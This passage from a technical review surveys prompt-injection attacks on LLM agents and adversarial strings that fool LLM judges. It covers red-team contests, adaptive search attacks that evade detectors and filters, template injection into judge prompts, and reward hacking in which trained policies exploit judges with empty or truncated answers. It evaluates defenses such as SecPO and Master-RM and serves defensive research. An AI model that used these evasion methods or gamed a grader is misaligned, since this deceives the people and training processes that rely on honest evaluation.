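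Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that nothing in the text can add a new action to the plan. They left these out because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defenses suit only a limited range of tasks, but the argument from the size of *A* does not apply to them, because the plan stays the same whatever the attacker writes.

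### What people found that the search did not

The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes for breaking 40 challenges, each pairing an agent with a task and an attacker's goal. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and they broke every challenge.

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69 percent of them within 800 tries. The contestants as a group succeeded on all 29, and in some cases the best participant needed as few as 50 tries. This comparison favors the contestants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search ran once. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. The group result may still be more relevant to a developer, because anyone can attack a public system.

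The contest also produced success rates per submission, which are easy to misread because they depend on who took part and how they spent their time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded with no defense and 23.8 percent succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard can only block texts, so it is unlikely to have made the agent more vulnerable, and the difference comes from how people submitted. The prize for each challenge went to the shortest successful text, so contestants who had found one kept sending shorter versions, and each version that worked counted as another success. Other contestants were beginners or sent the same text repeatedly.

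The task also affected how often attacks succeeded. Each defense had its own pair of user task and attacker's goal, and on those five pairs, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense ranged from 2.7 to 28.8 percent. Ranking the defenses by attack success rates in this contest would mostly reflect the difficulty of the tasks and the habits of the contestants.

A low success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to safety, because an attacker can try many times. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, from the security company Gray Swan, describes a later contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in three weeks. A total of 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, or about five per thousand attempts, to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks continued at a roughly constant pace until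 the end.

### Smaller studies of familiar defenses

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses that closely resemble those developers use to protect judges: delimiters, sandwich prompting, a warning in the prompt, paraphrasing, a perplexity filter, a trained detector, an LLM detector and fine-tuning on examples of attacks. The tests used 100 cases and two small open models, and the attacker had the weights of both the agent and the defense.

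Their attacks show what adapting to a defense involves in practice. Against a detector, they search for a string that lowers a combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{detect}}$$

where the first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to obey the planted instruction, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to call the text harmless. The weight α balances the two. Against the perplexity filter, they switched to an algorithm that builds fluent strings from left to right. Paraphrasing took two stages. They first found a string that made the agent obey, then searched for an addition that led the paraphraser to output that very string, so that the cleaning step delivered the attack.

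Every adapted attack succeeded more than 50 percent of the time. The trained detector had flagged 61 percent of the original handwritten attacks, but only 1 percent of the adapted ones on one model and 10 percent on the other. Fine-tuning had cut the success rate of handwritten attacks on the weaker model, Vicuna-7B, from 56 to 12 percent, but that protection disappeared against adapted attacks.

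Zhan and colleagues point out that their adaptive attacks succeeded more often against defended models than the original attacks did against undefended ones, but this compares optimized attacks with handwritten ones. On the stronger model, Llama3-8B, handwritten attacks worked only 9 percent of the time even without a defense, so most of the rise to over 50 percent comes from the optimizer. Measuring how much a defense still helps would require running the same optimizer on the undefended model. Zhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study how the defenses affect ordinary use.

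Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on that omission in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They argue that a test must measure both a defense's effectiveness against existing and adaptive attacks, with a wide range of planted instructions, and its utility on tasks with known answers. They then retested several defenses whose developers had claimed success on both measures.

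When Jia and colleagues compared models defended with StruQ and a related method, SecAlign, directly with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, StruQ's answers won 21.6 percent of the time and SecAlign's 36.4 percent, where equal quality would give about 50. On a set of seven language tasks with reference answers, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. In the original evaluations of the two methods, an LLM judge compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the defended and undefended models won about equally often. That comparison could miss a loss in quality, because two models can both beat a weak opponent and still differ a good deal from each other.

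The claims about security had rested mainly on a single planted instruction, which told the model to print a short fixed phrase. With varied instructions, a standard gradient attack scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign on the seven tasks. The score measures how well the model carried out the attacker's task, and for tasks with one right answer it equals the success rate. Both defenses delete their reserved markers from untrusted text, so Jia and colleagues adapted the attack by replacing the markers with the tokens that the model represents most similarly. The scores rose to 1.00 against StruQ and 0.46 against SecAlign. The same substitution did not help a handwritten template, possibly because it made the template about twice as long.

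The problem with detectors was different and lay in how they were assessed. Researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean text. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks texts, but a working detector also needs a threshold for deciding which texts to flag. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the seven tasks but flagged 89 percent of clean inputs. The later version that Nasr and colleagues tested barely interfered with the agent's ordinary work but let through nearly all the fixed attacks.

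Attention Tracker detects attacks by checking whether the model's attention shifts from the intended instruction to a planted one. Jia and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, and its AUC against fixed attacks was a perfect 1.00 on both. They then optimized the attack text, including the wording of the planted instruction, to keep the detector's suspicion score low. At its working threshold, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0 to 96 percent on one benchmark and from 69 to 100 percent on the other.

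### Are these attackers realistic?

Most of the successful searches took fewer than 100 tries, as the medians in the table show, so an attacker often doesn't need 800 tries on one essay. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the remaining concern, that hardly anyone would use hours of computing on one essay, by testing a deliberately modest attacker. This attacker has limited resources, doesn't know which defense it faces, and learns only whether an attack worked. In each round, a language model studies the ranked results of earlier texts and writes a new one. Each text has to work across several user requests, because the attacker can't know which one the agent will be handling.

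This attacker's search raised the success rate against four of the five defenses that had held the fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Against PIGuard, the rate rose from 0 to 28 percent. The exception was Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take instead of trying to recognize attacks. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, rebuilt the search of Nasr and colleagues with cheaper models and put the total price of 800 tries on each of the 80 AgentDojo items at under $200.

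The objection holds for attackers who get one try and have nothing to practice on. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, isolates the effect of repeated tries by keeping the attackers, the models under attack and the scoring the same. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0 to 1 percent on the attacker's opening message to 8.3 to 19.0 percent after 15 rounds of adaptation, depending on the model. The opening rate is the better guide for a student who gets one try at an unfamiliar judge.

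Stopping crude attacks may also be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one layer among several, and many people who try to cheat a grader will paste in something they found online. But a fixed test can show only that a defense stops a particular collection of attacks, which is a narrower claim than most developers make. The developer then has to weigh that benefit against the harm the defense does in ordinary use, and PIGuard's drop from 74 to 39 percent is a large loss to accept for stopping low-effort attacks.

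The most serious objection is that all of these experiments concern agents and chat models. An attacker has to lead an agent into a specific action, often through several steps, but only has to make a judge return a different number or word. Success rates against agents therefore do not predict success rates against judges. The argument at the start of this section applies to both, because it does not depend on what the model does with the text. Some of the experiments are also fairly close to judging. Data Sentinel protected a model that labels messages, and the seven tasks used by Jia and colleagues include detecting spam and hate speech.

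Judges are probably harder to protect than agents in one respect. The defenses that held up best restrict what untrusted text can influence, by fixing the agent's plan in advance or limiting its actions. A judge has to read the submission before reaching its verdict, and the verdict is what the attacker wants to change. Only attacks on defended judges can provide direct evidence, and researchers have run far fewer of those.

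### Training on searched attacks

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a defense trained on attacks could withstand a search, despite the record of failed defenses. Their method, SecPO, builds on Meta-SecAlign with two changes.

Meta-SecAlign learns from pairs of responses to a text with a planted instruction. The preferred response, *y_w*, answers the user's request, and the rejected one, *y_l*, follows the planted instruction. Its training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rewards the model for favoring *y_w* over *y_l* more strongly than the undefended model did on the same input. But the undefended model, when it sees the planted instruction, leans heavily toward obeying it. Measured from such a poor starting point, a modest improvement already looks good. SecPO measures from the undefended model's preferences on the clean version of the input:

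$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}\right)$$

Here π_θ gives the probabilities under the model in training, and π_undef gives those under the undefended model. *x_inj* is the input with the planted instruction, and *x_clean* is the same input without it. σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. In DPO, both denominators use *x_inj*. The change from DPO makes training give the most weight to the examples where the planted instruction had swayed the undefended model most.

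The other change is to the attacks in the training data. Meta-SecAlign used a fixed template, while Chen and colleagues attack the current model throughout training. They use a search called PAIR, in which one language model rewrites the attack and another scores the result. They allow 240 tries per example and train on the best attack found. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

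They then tested the finished model on questions it had not seen, each with a planted instruction. An attack counted as successful on a question if at least one of the permitted tries worked.

| | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| TAP search, 800 tries | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
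| PISmith, 10 tries | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Average utility, six benchmarks | 46.9% | 47.3% | 47.5% |

The three adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 89.6 percent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defense, and 10.5 percent against the newer one. Their average against the undefended model was over 99 percent. Utility did not fall with the newer defense. On the fixed test, shown in the top row of the table, the two defenses are less than half a point apart, so that test reveals little about how they perform against adaptive attacks.

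How much this proves depends on the attacks. None of the three was the search used in training, and all three used feedback from the defended model. The genetic search reproduces the one in Nasr and colleagues, and Chawin Sitawarin, who built the original, also worked on SecPO. TAP works much like PAIR, with one language model proposing rewrites and another scoring them, so it is less independent than it looks. PISmith is the most distinct of the three because it uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model against each defense. It had a 95 percent success rate against Meta-SecAlign, even though the test allowed it only 10 tries per item.

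However, all three are general-purpose programs. The test did not include an attack designed around SecPO's weaknesses, or a contest of the kind in which people broke every challenge. The team that built the defense also ran the tests, although it has published the code, training data and model weights so that others can test it. Chen and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may defeat their model.

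In a second experiment, the texts found while training the Llama model were reused unchanged to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The training attacks were therefore a fixed set, found by searching on a different model. The genetic search still succeeded on only 13.3 percent of items, compared with 93.7 percent when the same model was trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. So a fixed set can be good enough to train on if a strong search produced it, contrary to what Nasr and colleagues inferred from image classifiers. The new loss was also needed, since the success rate was 60.9 percent with the same attacks and the old DPO loss.

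The protection also extended to agents, which the training data did not include. On the 80 AgentDojo items, the search succeeded on 78.8 percent with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 percent with SecPO, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 87.6 to 90.7 percent. Some commercial models have also improved. A comparable search succeeded on 86 percent of items against GPT-5.2 and 11.3 percent against the later GPT-5.5.

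Most of the attacks that still worked on SecPO presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In a separate benchmark of agent tasks, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

The method is practical for judges because it requires knowing which part of the input is untrusted, and a judge's developer always knows this. But it trains a model to disregard instructions in that part, and a content attack contains no instructions. A judge also can't disregard the submission the way an agent can disregard a suspicious sentence in an email, because it has to judge the whole submission. Chen and colleagues checked the defended model's utility on nine benchmarks covering agent tasks, instruction following, science and mathematics, none of which involves judging another text.

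## What happened when hardened judges met newly searched inputs

The largest experiments on defended judges tested judges that check a response against a reference answer and reply yes or no. The best-known hardened judge of this kind is Master-RM, which Zhao and colleagues built in July 2025 after their failed training run. The model from that run had answered 94 percent of 5,000 new problems with the same two-word heading and nothing else. The judge that had supplied its reward marked about 90 percent of its replies correct.

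Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on 160,000 ordinary examples plus the 20,000 truncated openings labeled NO, then tested it with ten strings that contain no answer. Some are only punctuation, and others are phrases in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish that announce a solution. They used each string as the complete response to every question in five benchmarks. GPT-4o accepted these responses 14.6 percent of the time on average, and 53.6 percent of the time for its worst combination of string and benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter version of Master-RM accepted them 0.1 percent of the time on average, and 2.9 percent for its worst combination.

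The right baseline, however, is Multi-sub RM rather than GPT-4o. Multi-sub RM is an undefended judge that other researchers had trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 examples, without the truncated openings. It accepted the ten strings 1.1 percent of the time on average and 11.5 percent at worst. Before any training as a judge, the base model accepted them 12.6 percent of the time on average and 31.0 percent at worst. So ordinary training in comparing answers had already removed most of the weakness, and adding the truncated openings dealt with the rest.

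Zhao and colleagues also checked how well the judges agreed with human labels on ordinary responses. Five of them independently labeled 500 responses, 100 from each benchmark, and took the majority label. They could use a search engine but not a language model. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.90 between Master-RM and these labels and 0.91 for the undefended judge, a difference too small to matter with 500 items. On VerifyBench, a public test with human annotations, Master-RM was right 94.5 percent of the time and the undefended judge 95.0 percent. On a harder version, Master-RM was right 84.4 percent of the time and the undefended judge 82.5 percent. The thousands of extra NO labels therefore do not seem to have made the judge too strict.

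The attack test was weaker than the test of agreement. The ten strings were fixed and chosen without reference to Master-RM's responses. Zhao and colleagues showed how to find more by searching 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to the known strings. One text found this way fooled GPT-4o on half the questions in a school arithmetic benchmark. But they tried the new texts only on GPT-4o, not on Master-RM.

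### Searching a judge's own likely outputs

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), accepted for NeurIPS 2026, supplied a larger set of new strings. A model in training can exploit a judge only with text that it might write, and gradient searches mostly find gibberish that no model would produce on its own. Li, Wu and Liu therefore search among continuations to which a judge model itself assigns high probability.

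1. They show the model a question and the heading under which a solution would normally appear.
2. They keep the 300 most likely first tokens, extend these and keep the 200 most likely pairs, and continue with fewer and fewer candidates up to a length of seven tokens.
3. They place each candidate in the judge's full prompt as the response and compute

$$F = z_{\mathrm{No}} - z_{\mathrm{Yes}}$$

Here *z* is the raw score that the judge gives each word as the first token of its reply. If *F* is negative, the judge outputs "yes" and the string goes into the pool. Strings that work on many questions rank highest. The procedure uses 50 questions and takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU for each judge and dataset.

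This search is a fairly simple attack because it lacks the last step of the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. It uses the verdicts to choose which strings to keep, but not to change which strings the model proposes. Its strings are still hard to filter because their perplexity is between about 1 and 100, while strings from a gradient search had perplexities between a million and a hundred million.

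Li, Wu and Liu ran the search on six general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four datasets each. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90 percent of the items it had correctly rejected. The judge counts as fooled on an item if any string in the pool works. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the pool of 936 strings fooled the judge on 99.9 percent of these items, but the top-ranked string alone did so on 32.7 percent. This counting rule also favors the new strings in the comparison with the ten from Zhao and colleagues, since a pool of hundreds has many more chances to succeed.

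Li, Wu and Liu tested four judges trained specifically to check answers. For the main test, they reused strings found on the general-purpose models rather than searching on these judges, which makes this a transferred attack. The table gives the share of items on which at least one string worked, first for the ten older strings and then for the new pool.

| Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject |
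|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 0.0% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 99.4% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 0.3% → 49.5% |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 3.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0% → 2.3% | 0.6% → 10.8% | 0.0% → 9.2% | 0.6% → 2.5% |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.0% → 2.3% | 0.0% → 9.6% | 0.0% → 8.9% | 0.0% → 2.3% |

Omni-Judge, a Llama-based model that grades mathematics, had looked as safe as Master-RM on the older attack strings. Against the newly searched strings, it failed almost completely on the three mathematics datasets, while Master-RM still rejected the attack on at least 90 percent of items.

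Multi-sub RM did nearly as well as Master-RM without its special training, so that training explains little of this result. It lowered the success rate of the new strings by about one percentage point on MATH and by less on the other datasets. Both judges' resistance seems to come from the base model, the 160,000 ordinary examples, or both. Li, Wu and Liu report the figures for this comparison but do not make it themselves.

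Master-RM also faced only transferred strings, so an attacker who could see its verdicts might exceed the 2 to 10 percent.

### Why the two papers disagree about Omni-Judge

Omni-Judge's starting rate of almost zero is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues found that one of their ten strings fooled the judge on 49 percent of MATH problems, with an average of 14.3 percent over all strings and benchmarks. Li, Wu and Liu report 0.01 percent on MATH for all ten together. A difference in how the two groups counted successes can't explain the gap, because an attacker who may use any of the ten strings succeeds at least as often as one limited to a single string.

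Neither paper explains the gap, but their appendices suggest a cause. Both print the same prompt for Omni-Judge, which specifies a short report with the student's final answer, then TRUE or FALSE, then a justification. Li, Wu and Liu define the verdict by the scores of two words at the first position the judge generates. They checked this shortcut on general-purpose models, which answer with a single word, and found that it always matched the written verdict. The check did not include Omni-Judge. If they read Omni-Judge's verdict before it had written the student's answer, they may have recorded a different verdict from the one in the finished report. Their method still accepted correct answers 98.5 percent of the time, so its readings were not meaningless.

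General-Verifier fits the same explanation. It also reasons in writing before it decides, and the two papers' results for it differ widely. Zhao and colleagues fooled it on 66.8 percent of MATH problems with one string, while *AdvJudge-Zero* reports 0.0 percent for all ten. The papers roughly agree on Multi-sub RM and Master-RM, which reply with one word. They therefore disagree on exactly the judges that write something before their verdict. This evidence is circumstantial, and settling the matter would take a rerun with full reports. Until then, the safest conclusion is that Omni-Judge was much weaker than Master-RM against the new strings, and perhaps against the old ones too.

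### Replacing a response or adding to it

In all these tests the string replaces the response, so the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a few tokens that don't answer the question. This is realistic for a model in training, which can output whatever earns a reward. A student or a company would more often submit a real but wrong answer and add text to it.

To imitate this, Li, Wu and Liu took the reference answer to a different question, put it in a short sentence like one a student might write, and added one string at the end. Without a string, the judges accepted these wrong answers at most 2 percent of the time. With the strings, Omni-Judge was fooled on 58.1 percent of items, a small Llama model on 27.5 percent and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B on 23 percent. Three other Qwen and Gemma models were fooled on between 3.5 and 8 percent. Master-RM was not fooled on any of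 200 items, which puts its true rate for this attack below about 2 percent. The undefended Multi-sub RM was not fooled either.

A plausible reason for the lower rates is that the judge can check a definite wrong answer against the reference, which it can't do with only a heading or a stray symbol. The rates for replacement are therefore a poor guide to what a student could achieve, at least with this type of string.

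The strings also work in different ways on different judges. Many that fool Omni-Judge imitate the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Li, Wu and Liu removed every string that contained such a marker, a role name, an answer heading or a verdict word. On one set of strings, this cut the rate at which Omni-Judge was fooled from 30.4 to 1.4 percent, so a developer could probably protect it by cleaning the input. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3 to 94.5 percent. A single everyday word of acknowledgment fooled that judge on 50 to 87 percent of items, depending on the dataset, and a filter can't ban ordinary words from students' answers.

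### Hardening with the new strings

Li, Wu and Liu then used their attack strings to harden three judges: Omni-Judge, Multi-sub RM and Qwen3-30B. They trained each judge on 10,000 examples using LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. Half the examples were labeled correct and gave the reference answer after a casual lead-in. The other half contained an attack string alone, an attack string inside a plausible sentence, or an ordinary wrong answer.

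For testing, they held out all strings found on other model families. Omni-Judge, for example, was trained on strings from Llama models and tested on strings from Qwen and Gemma models. They compared drawing the training strings at random from the pool with drawing equally from nine classes based on form, such as imitation chat markers or copied headings. The table shows the share of items on which at least one string worked.

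| | Omni-Judge | Multi-sub RM | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, held-out strings | 30.4% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Hardened with random strings, held-out strings | 32.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Hardened with balanced classes, held-out strings | 10.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Hardened with random strings, second search | 31.0% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| Hardened with balanced classes, second search | 12.3% | not tested | not tested |

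The paper's abstract describes a reduction on Omni-Judge from 32.3 to 10.0 percent, comparing two ways of hardening the judge. Compared with the undefended judge, the reduction is from 30.4 to 10.0 percent. Hardening with random strings cut the rate from 99.1 percent to zero on the strings used for training but gave no improvement on the held-out strings.

After training on 50 strings, most of them from two classes, Omni-Judge was fooled on 0.7 percent of items by strings from the family it had trained on and on 99.9 percent by held-out strings. It had become far more vulnerable than before hardening. With ten training strings spread across the classes, the held-out rate was 4.0 percent. With five it was 1.3 percent, but that judge also rejected one in six correct answers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers may not repeat. The results still show the same gap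 between known and unknown attacks in judges that Nasr and colleagues found in agents.

The second search in the table repeated the original procedure on two general-purpose models with a different random selection of questions and produced 3,954 new strings. Omni-Judge with balanced hardening did about as well on these as on the earlier held-out strings, at 12.3 percent. The two Qwen-based judges rose from under 1 percent to about 9 and 10 percent. The larger pool may explain part of that rise. Li, Wu and Liu give no rates for the undefended judges on the new strings, so it is unclear how much the hardening helped against them.

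On clean inputs, the hardened judges in the table accepted between 99.9 and 100 percent of correct answers. The hardened Omni-Judge accepted only 9 of 11,400 ordinary wrong answers on MATH and 1 of 5,700 on the multi-subject dataset. These are easy cases because a "correct answer" here is the reference answer with a few words in front, so the judge only has to recognize a copy. Real responses put the same answer in another form or include it in a page of reasoning. On responses of that kind, Zhao and colleagues measured a kappa of only 0.81 between the original Omni-Judge and their human labels. The checks on the hardened version involve no human labels, so they can't show whether its agreement with people went up or down.

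### The search on the hardened judges

Only one search, reported in an appendix to *AdvJudge-Zero*, used the hardened judges themselves to generate strings. Li, Wu and Liu had each hardened judge generate likely continuations, discarded any that contained the right answer, and tested whether the judge would accept the rest. Omni-Judge accepted none of its 50 candidates, Qwen3-30B accepted none of 807, and Multi-sub RM accepted 18 of 685.

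This search was adaptive, since it ran on the defended judges, but it seems to have been weak, because a similar search did poorly on the simplest check, a run on an undefended judge. When Li, Wu and Liu ran that similar search on Omni-Judge, they found 526 strings that got a favorable verdict, but 491 of them contained a correct answer and the other 35 each worked on only one question. Strings borrowed from other models had fooled the same judge on nearly every mathematics question.

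The results for Qwen3-30B support the same conclusion. After hardening, strings from other models succeeded on about 10 percent of items, but the search on Qwen3-30B itself found none that worked. An attacker with access to the judge could have started with the strings from other models and varied the ones that came closest to succeeding. Li, Wu and Liu did not test an attack that used the hardened judge's verdicts to improve its next proposals.

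Of the 18 successes against Multi-sub RM, 15 were template injections. The judge's prompt introduces the reference answer with a heading, and these responses copied the heading and put a false reference answer under it. Li, Wu and Liu exclude them from their main count because they consider template injection a separate type of attack that cleaning the input can stop, but an attacker would have no reason to avoid it. Of the other three successes, one was a correct answer with different spacing, which the judge rightly accepted. The judge wrongly accepted the other two, one with a lowercase letter and one with a wrong coefficient.

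Template injection also worked against General-Verifier, which had appeared almost immune to transferred strings. Ten handwritten injections, modeled on the layout of its own prompt, fooled it on 32 of 100 MATH problems but only 1 of 100 GSM8K problems. It still accepted 99 percent of correct answers, so the judge was working normally. Its earlier near-zero rates showed only that strings made for other prompts did not fit its own.

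### Training a model against the hardened judge

In the other adaptive test in *AdvJudge-Zero*, the attacker was a policy trained against the hardened judge from start to finish. Li, Wu and Liu trained a small policy of 0.5 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. The judge, Qwen3-30B, supplied the reward. They ran the training ten times with the undefended judge and ten times with the version hardened on random strings. A run counted as collapsed if the judge falsely accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 responses.

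Five of the 10 runs collapsed with the undefended judge and none with the hardened judge. The average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. On GSM8K, collapses fell from 3 of 10 to 0 of 10. That difference could be chance with so few runs, but the median number of false acceptances also fell, from 86 to 17. The policy also learned slightly more mathematics, with the share of correct responses over a run rising from 15.4 to 19.0 percent on MATH and from 6.2 to 12.8 percent on GSM8K. The correctness check was rough, as it mainly looked for the reference answer somewhere in the text.

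Of the undefended judge's 13,190 false acceptances over the two datasets, 11,594 were of empty responses, compared with 74 for the hardened judge. The search starts from strings of at least one token, so it could not have produced an empty response, and the hardening therefore worked against an input outside its training strings. This is good evidence for the defense, and better than the search on the hardened judges provides. But the attacker was a very small model with limited training, and two of the ten hardened runs on MATH ended with responses averaging under 30 words, though they stayed below the limit for false acceptances.

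Reward hacking persisted in two other settings. A larger, 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the undefended Qwen3-30B as the judge earned 96, 164 and 191 false acceptances in three runs. It solved more problems honestly and relied less on tricks, but still used them. Li, Wu and Liu do not report results for this policy with the hardened judge, which would have been a harder test of the defense. With General-Verifier as the judge, all five runs collapsed, and about half of all responses were false acceptances. The policy learned to submit solutions that broke off before the answer, and General-Verifier then made up an answer in its own reasoning and approved it.

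They also tried three versions of Omni-Judge: one undefended, one hardened with random strings and one hardened with balanced classes. They could not tell whether hardening prevents collapse, because training did not collapse even with the undefended version. The small policy never wrote the imitation chat markers that fool this judge, and Omni-Judge correctly rejected its empty and garbled responses.

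These runs reverse the judges' ranking from the test of transferred strings. Omni-Judge had the worst rates in that test but caused no collapse in training, while General-Verifier had the best rates but led to collapse in every run. The rates for a pool of strings depend on whether those strings work against the judge, and a policy in training finds its own strings. A developer choosing a judge for training may learn more from a short trial run with the intended policy than from any collection of strings.

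### Filters in front of a judge

Two smaller studies provide the remaining evidence, which concerns filters and cleaning steps. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, put three filters in front of their judges. One flagged text with unusual perplexity, another flagged phrases typical of injected commands, and the third was a small classifier trained on 10,000 harmless and hostile prompts. Their attack was a genetic search, which keeps a population of 50 texts, combines and mutates the best of them, and repeats this for up to 20 generations, using at most 1,000 queries per attack.

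Texts from this search evaded all three filters together 42.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.5 percent for a plain handwritten command. The search texts evaded single filters 58 to 68 percent of the time, so combining the filters helped. These figures count undetected texts, whether or not they changed the verdict. Without any filter, the same search changed verdicts or moved scores by at least two points on 43 to 74 percent of items, depending on the judge. Maloyan's later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports the same 42.1 percent as the attack success rate under the combined defenses, but the share of texts that both passed the filters and changed the verdict was probably lower.

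It is also unclear how far the attack was fitted to the filters. Maloyan and Namiot describe a search that gives a weight of 0.8 to the change in score and 0.2 to avoiding detection, but it estimated the risk of detection from perplexity and keywords, not from the actual filters. In the thesis, the second part of the score measures how closely the attack resembles the original text, which has nothing to do with the filters. The only text from the search that the 2025 paper prints contains a phrase on the filter's own published list. A search that used the filters' real output would have avoided such phrases, and its attacks would probably have passed the filters more often.

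Maloyan and Namiot report neither clean agreement nor false alarms for these defenses. This gap is especially serious for the perplexity filter, which flags any text whose perplexity varies too much between passages. An honest essay that quotes a formula or a line of code could easily be flagged. Committees of models resisted attacks better, and attacks on a committee of seven models from different families succeeded 19.3 percent of the time. But the published search targets a single model, and an attacker who could query the whole committee might succeed more often.

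Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, studied judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. Search companies and researchers use such ratings to compare search engines. They tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, on a standard collection of passages with human relevance labels. They inserted text in eight languages, either commands to the judge or the words of the query.

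The defense was PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injected text before the judge reads the passage. It handled commands well in any language. It mostly did not remove inserted query words, because a passage that repeats the words of a query does not look like an attack. Vo and colleagues then changed PromptArmor to look for inserted queries, and it removed nearly all of them. They next tried rephrased queries generated by another model and irrelevant text written to resemble a natural passage, and some of both got past the defense.

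These adaptive attacks involved no search. The researchers picked a new type of text because the repaired defense had stopped the old one. It is harder to tell how well the new texts worked than the paper suggests. On Qwen3-32B, irrelevant text led the judge to overrate passages in up to 35 percent of cases. With rephrased queries, the rate was 32 percent in English and 27 or 28 percent in the other seven languages. But it was also 28 to 30 percent for the commands and direct queries that the filter was supposed to have removed. Because the rate hardly changes with the attack, the filter itself may be causing the overrating. Vo and colleagues noticed that it sometimes deleted legitimate text when there was nothing to remove, and they warn that this can distort the ratings.

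Finding out would require running the defended judge on clean passages. Vo and colleagues give clean error rates only for the undefended judges, and leave the entry for the defended ones blank because there was no attack to stop. Even the undefended rate for Qwen3-32B is uncertain, since it is 23 percent in the text and 26 percent in the table. On GPT-OSS-20B, most error rates under attack were within a few percentage points of the clean rate, so any effect there was small. The clearest case of an attack that beat the repaired filter is the irrelevant text on Qwen3-32B, which contained neither a command nor a copy of the query for a filter to find.

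## How to count a successful attack on a judge

Suppose a yes/no judge grades 200 wrong answers, all of which it should reject. Before any attack, it wrongly accepts 40 of them. An attacker then adds a phrase to every answer, and the judge accepts 70, made up of 38 of the original 40 and 32 new ones. A paper could report the "attack success rate" as 35 percent (70 of 200), 20 percent (32 of the 160 answers the judge had first rejected) or 15 percent (a net gain of 30 out of 200).

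The 20 percent figure is the flip rate. If *v* is the verdict on the unaltered answer, *v′* is the verdict on the altered one, and 1 is the verdict the attacker wants, then

$$\mathrm{Flip\ rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i = 0 \text{ and } v'_i = 1]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i = 0]}$$

Li, Wu and Liu count this way in *AdvJudge-Zero*. The flip rate leaves out errors the judge was already making, which can make a bad defense look good. Suppose a defense makes the judge so lenient that it accepts 100 of the 200 wrong answers before any attack. Those 100 drop out of the calculation, and they were probably the easiest to flip. The flip rate can then fall even though the judge has become worse. A fairer comparison uses only the items that both the defended and the undefended judge got right before the attack, and also reports how many each got wrong at that stage.

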